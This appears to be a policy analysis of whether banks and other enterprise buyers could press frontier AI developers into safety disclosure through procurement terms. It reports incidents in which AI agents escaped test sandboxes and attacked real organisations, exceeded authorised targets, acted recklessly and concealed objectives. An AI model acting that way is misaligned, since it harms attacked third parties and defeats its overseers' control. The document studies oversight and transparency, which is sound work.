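# Can coordinated enterprise procurement push frontier AI developers toward safety disclosure?

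## What buyers could ask for, and how a purchase becomes a demand

Enterprise procurement is how a large organisation chooses, vets and contracts with its suppliers. Banks, insurers, hospitals and ministries now buy artificial intelligence this way, and many of their supply chains lead back to one of a few frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These models can write software, browse the web and operate a computer with little supervision. They might also help someone make a weapon, or act in ways nobody asked for, and the developers know far more about these dangers than their customers do.

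A buyer could narrow that gap by refusing to sign or renew a contract unless the developer supplies safety disclosure, meaning information about a model's dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour, safeguards, tests and incidents. Large customers in other industries already influence how their suppliers behave. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules affect labour conditions and environmental performance at their suppliers. It argues that procurement could have a similar effect in AI, though market forces alone would not be enough. One bank is only one of a developer's many customers, so much depends on whether purchasers can form a buyer coalition and set the same condition.

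### What buyers ask about already

Large companies ask their suppliers a lot of questions. For American banks, the standard reference is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve issued in June 2023 with two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It lists fourteen subjects for a bank to consider before it takes on a vendor, including finances, insurance, staff background checks, information security and recovery from outages. In practice, a bank asks who can read its data and how quickly service returns after a failure.

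None of the fourteen headings covers how the product itself behaves, including whether it might exceed its instructions, deceive its user or help someone plan an attack. The general language leaves room for these questions, since a bank should establish that the vendor can perform the activity as expected and in a safe and sound manner. But a procurement officer working down the list would probably not think to ask about dangerous or misaligned model behaviour.

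The two sets of questions overlap in places. Prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email hijacks an AI agent, is both a security problem and a misbehaviour problem. Elsewhere they differ in who is harmed. An outage or a data leak harms the bank directly. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers the bank no more than anyone else, so the bank has little commercial reason to ask about it. Agents that overstep their authority fall in between, because they may do so inside the bank's own systems.

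US regulators have sent banks mixed signals about AI. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) records that the same three agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the models they rely on in April 2026. The new text leaves out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", a sentence that American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* highlights. Agentic AI stayed outside the agencies' guidance during the year, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Yet *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Fed and other US regulators were asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank can't answer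 that with a vendor's encryption policy, because the answer requires evidence that only the developer, or someone the developer lets in, can produce.

### Six kinds of safety evidence

Much of the public evidence appears in system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics ranging from attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden answers to outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing organisation Apollo Research. A buyer could ask for any of the following.

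- Capability tests measure what a model can do or help a person do. Anthropic had expert teams work through scientific scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. In the passages that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the system card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
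- Misbehaviour tests look for conduct that nobody requested. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for that model, the company described giving models difficult or impossible tasks and counting how often they went beyond the authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did.
- Safeguard tests probe the barriers against misuse, which include the model's own refusals and separate filters that screen its traffic. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers one such test by an outside assessor. With the separate filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.
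- Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had three times broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked other companies' systems. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, treated the episodes as a warning to the industry.
- Safety policies state in advance which capabilities call for which precautions. Anthropic's has a threshold called CB-1 for help in making known chemical or biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and deploys it with expanded biological safeguards.
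- Interpretability evidence consists of findings about a model's internal workings, as opposed to its outputs. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal. Analysis of its internals indicated that the model registers those actions as transgressive while it takes them, something that would be hard to establish from the actions alone.

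Buyers would learn more by asking for these disclosures together. After the sandbox incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". A customer who had asked only for the rating would have learned only that it had changed, while one who also had the incident reports could work out which permissions to take away from its own agents. A useful request for test scores would also cover the thresholds. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher result would have crossed the line. For the 48% figure, the request would also cover how the older model behaved with its production safeguards on, since customers bought it in that form.

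### One purchase, from need to renewal

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to investigate suspicious payments. It first decides what the agent will do and which systems it may access. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank's finances, the guidance treats the activity as critical, and the plan may go to the board. The bank then writes its requirements for bidders, which is its first chance to attach a disclosure condition. The condition may be a floor, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, or a discriminator, which only improves the bidder's score. The bank can still walk away easily at this stage because it has not built anything around one vendor's model.

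Some purchases skip this step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable as available to all users at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. A department can start paying for Fable without a tender, which leaves no occasion to state conditions. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model with looser cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so in that case the developer vets the buyer.

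The next stage is vendor review, which banks call due diligence. The bank sends a questionnaire and reads documents such as a SOC report, in which an auditor examines the supplier's controls. It can also ask for the results of misbehaviour tests, a list of incidents and the names of outside testers. If the vendor declines, guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies advises the bank to document the gap and then find other information, add controls of its own or consider a different vendor. The guidance does not have the force of law, and the purchase can go ahead without the answer. A refusal therefore has consequences for the developer only if the bank has decided beforehand to impose them.

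Even if the government has tested a model, the bank still has to do this work and remains responsible for the deployment. Raconteur, a British business publication, notes that AISI tests frontier models for ways around their guardrails but does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation.

A contract can turn a buyer's request into a duty. A vendor may open with standard terms, and the bank can ask for changes. The guidance suggests several clauses that would need little redrafting to cover safety: notice of events that pose a significant risk to the bank, notice of major operational changes, regular reports, a right to audit and a right to end the contract. A safety version might require the developer to report within days that a model had escaped a test environment, or to provide new test results before replacing a model version.

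The clause about new versions may matter most. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, and the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November. A bank that switches to each new model but reviews its vendors only once a year would spend much of that year running a model it had never examined.

Once the agent is in use, the bank monitors the vendor through reports and meetings, and sometimes tests the vendor's controls directly. An audit right lets the bank or an independent auditor check, for instance, whether the safeguards the developer described are running on the bank's account. Notices and audits help only a bank that can act on them, and many apparently cannot. Crosman (2026) reported in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that a Wolters Kluwer study found most banks unprepared to stop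 or report a model that misbehaves.

At renewal, the bank can ask for evidence that did not exist when it first signed, and make the new term depend on receiving it. But by then the agent may be tied into the payment systems, and switching suppliers would take time and money. The bank may therefore have less bargaining power than it had at the start, which is a reason to write the duty into the first contract.

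### Direct and indirect purchase

So far the bank has dealt directly with the developer, but it could also buy through a cloud platform or buy a finished product that runs on someone else's model. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through its own programming interface and through Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If the bank buys through AWS, Amazon is an intermediary between it and OpenAI. The makers of Devin, a software-engineering agent, announced that they would integrate GPT-6 Astra on launch day. A bank with a Devin licence would depend on how Astra behaves without having dealt with OpenAI.

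In that position the bank needs a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. The guidance's section on subcontracting suggests that banks ask for notice of subcontractors, periodic results of their audits, and a right to end the contract without penalty if the subcontracting arrangements breach it. But an intermediary cannot pass on information the developer has not given it, and a small software company may have less influence over OpenAI than the bank has.

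Indirect purchase matters most for small institutions. In *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, Ni (2026) reports that community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulators to set standards for the added risk. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* lists AI vendors, cloud providers and frontier developers among the parties banks increasingly rely on, and raises the question of what happens when a critical provider changes its model.

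A long supply chain also makes it harder to know which evidence applies. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested rarely refused with the separate filters off and always refused with production safeguards on. A test result therefore applies to the configuration tested, and a bank buying through an intermediary has to find out which configuration it is getting.

### Who gets to read the answer

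A developer that agrees to disclose safety information can publish it, share it with customers under a confidentiality agreement, or give it to an independent assessor. For people outside the deal (researchers, regulators without access, rival buyers, anyone exposed to the risk), this choice can matter as much as what the developer discloses.

Publication lets outsiders find faults. Mowshowitz, for example, could object to a missing threshold because Anthropic had published the card. But a developer will withhold from the public anything that might help an attacker or a competitor, and even Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions.

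Customers who agree to confidentiality may see more than the public does, but outsiders can't see what they were shown. Two banks could receive different accounts of the same model and never discover it. Few banks probably employ anyone able to judge a virology test. What a bank's examiners learn is not shared freely either. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), in which trade groups propose reforms to the 2023 guidance, discusses confidential supervisory information as one of the problems in sharing information about vendors.

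An assessor can examine sensitive material and report a conclusion without releasing the material. Moreira Tomei and colleagues present such audits as a middle way between secrecy and full publication. In the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment, SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Outsiders could read its summary on 2 December. The safeguard changed before the release, which a reader of the published card could not have brought about. The developer must grant access, however, and outsiders benefit only if the assessor may publish.

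A bank acting only in its own interest will probably settle for confidential answers, since those satisfy its risk committee. For outsiders to learn anything, the purchase condition has to require publication or a published assessment.

### What would count as success

Buyer pressure succeeds when it produces evidence that is new, bears on a decision, can be checked by someone other than the developer, and would not have appeared without that pressure. A questionnaire answered with extracts from the system card provides no new evidence. Evidence bears on a decision if it could change whether a bank buys, what access it gives an agent, or how a regulator or researcher judges the developer. Nobody can check a signed assurance that a model is safe if it comes without supporting evidence.

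The last requirement is the hardest to establish. OpenAI's fall from 48% to 0% is useful to a buyer, but the company reported it in a launch announcement that called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned", so it had its own reasons to publish. SecureBio's finding about refusals was new and led to a repair, but it came from pre-release testing, not a sale. Developers also disclose because laws require it or because an incident has become news. Evidence for crediting buyers would include a purchase condition that came before the disclosure and matches it, and preferably a comparable developer that faced no such condition and did not disclose. Suppose a group of banks made renewal depend on an outside assessor measuring how often the agents they use exceed their authority, with the results made public. If a developer had refused to release that figure but then let the assessor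 in, and no law required it to, the banks could fairly claim credit.

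## What frontier developers disclose now, and what made them do it

Developers publish some safety information without any buyer demanding it, so a purchase condition should be credited only with the disclosure it adds. The broadest measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies that build general-purpose models.

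### The Transparency Index

A company gets one point for each of 100 items on which it publishes enough information. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. Two researchers score every item separately and settle their disagreements, and the companies can then contest the result. The edition covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it doesn't score the models a bank would buy today.

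The average score on the Index was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one.

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, earning 15% of the available points for basic facts such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for usage statistics, 26% for computing power and 32% for risks. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. IBM alone released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

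The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. Part of the fall comes from a stricter test, since the team wrote 55 new items for 2025 and kept only nine old ones unchanged. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report describing the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but no such report for Llama 4.

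One result seems to support the case for buyer pressure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) scored 68 on average, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. All four companies prepared their own reports for the Index, and such reports score about twice as high as those the researchers compile. Amazon scored 39, no better than Google. The lead is also widest on data and computing power. On risks, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% of the points, while Amazon and Writer earned 40%. Business customers may well push developers to disclose more about copyright and data, but the scores provide little evidence that they do the same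 for risks.

The researchers have obtained disclosures by asking for them, without buying anything. For the 2024 edition, they sent every company the same questions, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items each. In 2025, some developers described for the first time how they protect their models from theft. Many had promised the Biden administration that they would take such precautions, but an earlier review found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about them.

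The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports then fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The companies that declined lost no sales as a result, but buyers could change that. Wan and colleagues do not expect current market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects companies disclose least about.

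### What system cards miss

OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards two days apart in September 2026, OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Both companies use outside testers. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments names British and American government institutes and METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

The 2025 Index suggests what such documents tend to omit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned a point for disclosing the properties of its training data or its computing power. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a score came from memorization.

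Developers also can't disclose in a card what their tests failed to find. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model. Anthropic built on that result in its card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. It had rated Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as a very low alignment risk. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. On 24 July, Anthropic's staff were also identifying tests in which Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into real companies' systems.

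A buyer reading the Opus 5 card therefore needed to know whether an older model's rating still held. The text of a card can also change after publication. Anthropic corrected its June card two days after publishing it. A contract that refers to a system card should identify the version and require notice when the developer revises a conclusion.

### Voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish policies stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do as a model approached those risks. The policies were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

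The Seoul commitments probably influenced some companies more than others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, both before the summit. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the commitments as related to its policy, but that does not show that they caused it. Amazon and Meta published their policies in February 2025, as the commitments' deadline arrived, which is much stronger evidence that the summit influenced them.

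Signing in Seoul did not guarantee detailed disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the thirteen companies they studied disclosed risk thresholds. Mistral and xAI, which had both signed, were not among the seven.

### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned parts of these policies into legal requirements. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. The penalty for a violation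 can be up to $1 million.

A bank that asks for a summary of risk tests is therefore asking for something the developer must already publish. It would add more to disclosure by asking for the results behind the summary.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. Customers have no right to the reports, which the law exempts from public records requests.

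The EU AI Act requires model developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. They must also give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, documentation to help them understand its capabilities and limitations. This documentation must include the tasks the model suits, acceptable uses, input and output formats, technical requirements and some information about training data. The required contents do not include incidents or the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

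The regulator receives much more. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Those that sign the code of practice, which explains how to comply, send the AI Office a safety and security report on each such model. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A bank that builds its own agent on a model may count as a downstream provider, but even then it has no right to the full report. A buyer coalition could ask for a redacted copy, which would take the developer less work than producing new evidence because the report already exists.

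These duties began in August 2025, with penalties following a year later. Seven of the thirteen companies in the Index had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed part of it. Signatories, counting xAI, scored 11.2 points higher than the rest, but Wan and colleagues believe the code appeared too late to have affected the scores. The one sign of its influence they found was in Google's safety framework, to which Google added harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the code.

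### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the newest set of promises, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the agreement as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

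The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January.

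Buyers did not create these audits, but they could make them more useful. An auditor's findings help a customer only if the developer shares them outside the company, which a contract signed in early 2027 could require. The contract could also set a penalty for missing the deadline, which the accord does not.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

Anthropic's sandbox incidents during cybersecurity tests became public nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident from its own tests. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that someone had mistakenly left open in an outside partner's test environment.

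The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Tom's Hardware supplies the date of Hugging Face's own announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team, though leaders handling a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance |
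| 11–12 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by autonomous agents | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and named its models publicly | Hugging Face and the public |
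| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its own test records and found three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified its testing partner and the three affected organisations, one of which it had trouble reaching | The partner and two of the organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its findings | The public |

Each disclosure helped bring about the next. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI identified itself as the source. Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search 141,006 of its test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything and might never have known without the search.

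Security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry then pressed OpenAI to share what it had learned (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent one the same day. Some of the executives may have come from customer companies, but the reported pressure was a general call for answers rather than a condition of purchase.

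Anthropic's later disclosures were also partly due to an outside assessor, METR. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a batch that their first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. They widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Separately, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests on 4 August.

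In September Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had treated the incidents mostly as operational failures in which models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards that belief and had acted recklessly. In a simulated repeat of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

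Customers played no visible part in this sequence. OpenAI states that the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked, and Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to customer data. An ordinary supplier contract requires notice of data breaches and outages, so it probably would not have required either company to report these events. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident does not obviously cover them either, because they happened in tests and neither company reported any injury.

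A contract clause requiring prompt notice would have saved little time, since OpenAI went public two days after its alert and Anthropic six days after identifying its first three incidents. Finding them took far longer, with the January incident going unnoticed until August. To shorten that delay, buyers would have to ask how a developer monitors its own tests and how often it searches the records.

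### What customers have won

No enterprise customers are publicly known to have made a frontier developer release safety evidence it would otherwise have withheld. A confidentiality agreement could conceal such a case, but the case would then set no public precedent.

Customers mostly get assurance about security. Anthropic and OpenAI run online portals where customers can find certificates and request audit reports, some of which require a confidentiality agreement. These documents cover matters such as access controls and data handling, not how a model behaves.

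Some customers can also test a model before launch. Anthropic gave a group of them early access to Fable 5, and their own tests gave them direct evidence of how the model performs on their work. Anthropic included their feedback in its launch announcement, where it served as advertising.

Customers came closest to a collective victory in a dispute over their own data. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a policy of retaining business customers' data to look for misuse, and customers objected to how it would store and review the data. On 1 September, less than three months after the model's launch, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's systems still check for misuse, but customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's employees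 no longer review them.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that, according to Anthropic, more than 100 customers helped with the design, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. In a statement, Wells Fargo called the result "exactly what we asked for".

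So large buyers can change a frontier developer's terms within a few months when many of them want the same thing. Each buyer in this case had a direct interest in the outcome because the logs could contain its own secrets. The buyers also had an alternative in OpenAI, which The Stack notes had introduced a similar policy the month before.

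## When a buyer's demand outweighs a developer's reasons for silence

Customers persuaded Anthropic to change how it stores their data, but they have not visibly persuaded any developer to release safety evidence. This is surprising because a well-known economic theory predicts that sellers with good products will disclose their quality voluntarily.

### Why silence should look like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in separate papers in 1981. In a simple example, many sellers have products that range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. Every seller above 50 would then do better to prove its quality. Once those sellers have done so, buyers know that a silent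 seller is between 0 and 50, so they offer it 25. Sellers above 25 now have a reason to disclose, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

The companies in the 2025 Transparency Index disclosed little about risks, which suggests that frontier AI doesn't work this way. If it did, a bank would treat a missing test result as a failed test, and developers would publish their results to avoid suspicion.

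One reason is that disclosure costs something. If proving quality costs each seller 10, sellers whose quality is below 20 stay silent. A seller at exactly 20 would keep 10 after paying for the proof, and would also get 10 by staying silent, because that is the silent group's average quality. At a cost of 25, half the sellers stay silent, and buyers can no longer tell a mediocre product from a terrible one.

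The theory also assumes that sellers can withhold the truth but can't misstate it. AI developers design many of their own tests and choose which to report. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do but fall short of misconduct. Sometimes the developer itself doesn't know the truth. In its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It adds that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

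Buyers have to know that the seller holds the evidence and be able to understand it. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so customers could not have inferred anything about what it knew from its silence that spring. A purchasing department that can't tell a good virology result from a bad one has no basis for marking down a developer that omits the result.

Even a fully informed buyer would have little reason to pay more for a model that was safer only for other people. The theory works better for risks to the customer, such as an agent that exceeds its permissions.

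### The market case, tested

Moreira Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about markets. They treat uncertainty about AI as something that lowers its value to a buyer, using the formula

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the outcome could vary, and λ is the buyer's aversion to risk. Suppose a bank expects an agent to bring in $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and its λ is 1. The agent is worth $6 million to the bank. If safety evidence halves the standard deviation, the value rises to $8 million, and the developer can charge more.

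Developers that reduce risk are expected to win more procurement contracts, and competitors are expected to copy them. Standardised disclosures would help buyers without AI expertise compare suppliers. The main example of a powerful purchaser is the US military, whose rules shape how its contractors work. NASA's strict requirements for the Apollo programme also pushed suppliers towards more reliable technology.

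These examples show that purchasing can change how suppliers behave, but they come from outside AI and involve unusually powerful buyers. The US military's annual budget is $916 billion. NASA paid companies to build things to its own specifications, while a bank usually buys the same AI model as everyone else.

Under the formula, disclosure can also reduce sales. As the paper acknowledges, E(X) covers the buyer's private return and omits harm to other people unless someone deliberately includes it. Evidence could reveal more risk than the buyer had assumed. In an extension of the formula, a buyer with less information may become more or less cautious. If having less information makes customers less cautious, as the paper suggests can happen in a period of AI hype, a developer that informs them may sell less.

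A worried customer might also accept an indemnity, a promise to cover its legal losses, instead of evidence. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity protects the bank from some of the consequences of a failure but gives it no information about how likely the failure is. If an indemnity costs less than disclosure, the developer will probably offer it first.

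### When giving in pays

A developer has a financial reason to meet a demand for disclosure when

revenue at stake × chance it leaves × margin > cost of disclosing

The revenue at stake is what the buyers making the demand spend with the developer. The chance of losing that revenue should include only departures that the refusal would cause, since some customers would have left anyway. The margin is the share of lost revenue that would have been profit.

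The following numbers are invented. A developer earns $20 billion a year from enterprises, and a buyer coalition accounts for 10% of that, or $2 billion. At a 50% margin, the coalition brings in $1 billion of profit. If refusing to disclose creates a 5% chance that the coalition leaves, the expected loss is $50 million. At a 50% chance, it is $500 million.

Both losses shrink when computing capacity is scarce, because the developer can sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else. If it resells 80% of that capacity at the same price, it loses only a fifth as much.

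| Chance that the coalition leaves | Expected loss without resale | Expected loss if 80% of the capacity is resold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $100 million |

Suppose disclosure would cost the developer $75 million. If the developer can't resell the coalition's capacity, it should disclose once the chance of losing the coalition passes 7.5%. If it can resell that capacity, the threshold rises to 37.5%. A large, sincere coalition could therefore still fail because other customers were waiting for the same capacity.

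### How much revenue a coalition could hold

Anthropic's prospectus allows a better estimate of the first term than was possible before October 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Usage-based fees, mostly from businesses and developers, made up 79% of that revenue, and subscriptions made up the rest.

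Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue over those nine months, and none exceeded 10%. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that the two largest customers in 2025, which the prospectus does not name, each accounted for 12%. Putting a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at stake would therefore now take two or three companies acting together.

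Other customers would have to form a very large group to supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, and that together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. They spent roughly $2.2 million each on average. It would take about 1,600 customers of that size to reach 10% of revenue, and more if the very largest stayed out. A group of 100 average-sized customers would supply well under 1%.

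A coalition's spending is harder to count when it goes through cloud companies. Amazon and Google handled 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026, so a coalition may be paying for Anthropic's models under contracts that Anthropic didn't sign. But a bank that buys through a cloud platform can often find a competing model on the same platform, which makes it easier to switch.

Enterprise buyers probably have less leverage over OpenAI than over Anthropic. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* estimates that businesses supply about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, while consumers supply most of OpenAI's.

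### Would the buyers really leave?

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment and can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering lower prices to enterprises that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. A customer that accepts the discount loses much of its ability to threaten to leave, so it should settle any disclosure terms before signing.

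Large companies also tend to use several models. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* cites a survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm a16z, which found that 44% of their companies used Anthropic's models by December 2025, often alongside OpenAI's. Such a customer can threaten to move some of its work to a competitor, and a developer is more likely to believe that than a threat to cancel outright.

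Customers shift their spending when they have a strong reason. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to rivals' better models and partly to data-retention terms that customers disliked. That is one commentator's reading, but it would help explain why Anthropic revised those terms so quickly.

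Moving an agent that is built into a company's systems is harder. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, advises companies to secure portable data formats and written exit terms before signing, because afterward "you are asking your vendor for a favor". She recalls that when a major database supplier stopped developing software for a server platform in 2011, customers running critical systems on it had contracts but no convenient alternative.

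A customer also needs a better supplier to switch to. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that in mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of enterprise usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. The a16z survey put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models at 56%. These are investors' survey estimates of two different measures, and Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Dataconomy's *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* (2025). Payment data from the corporate card company Ramp showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

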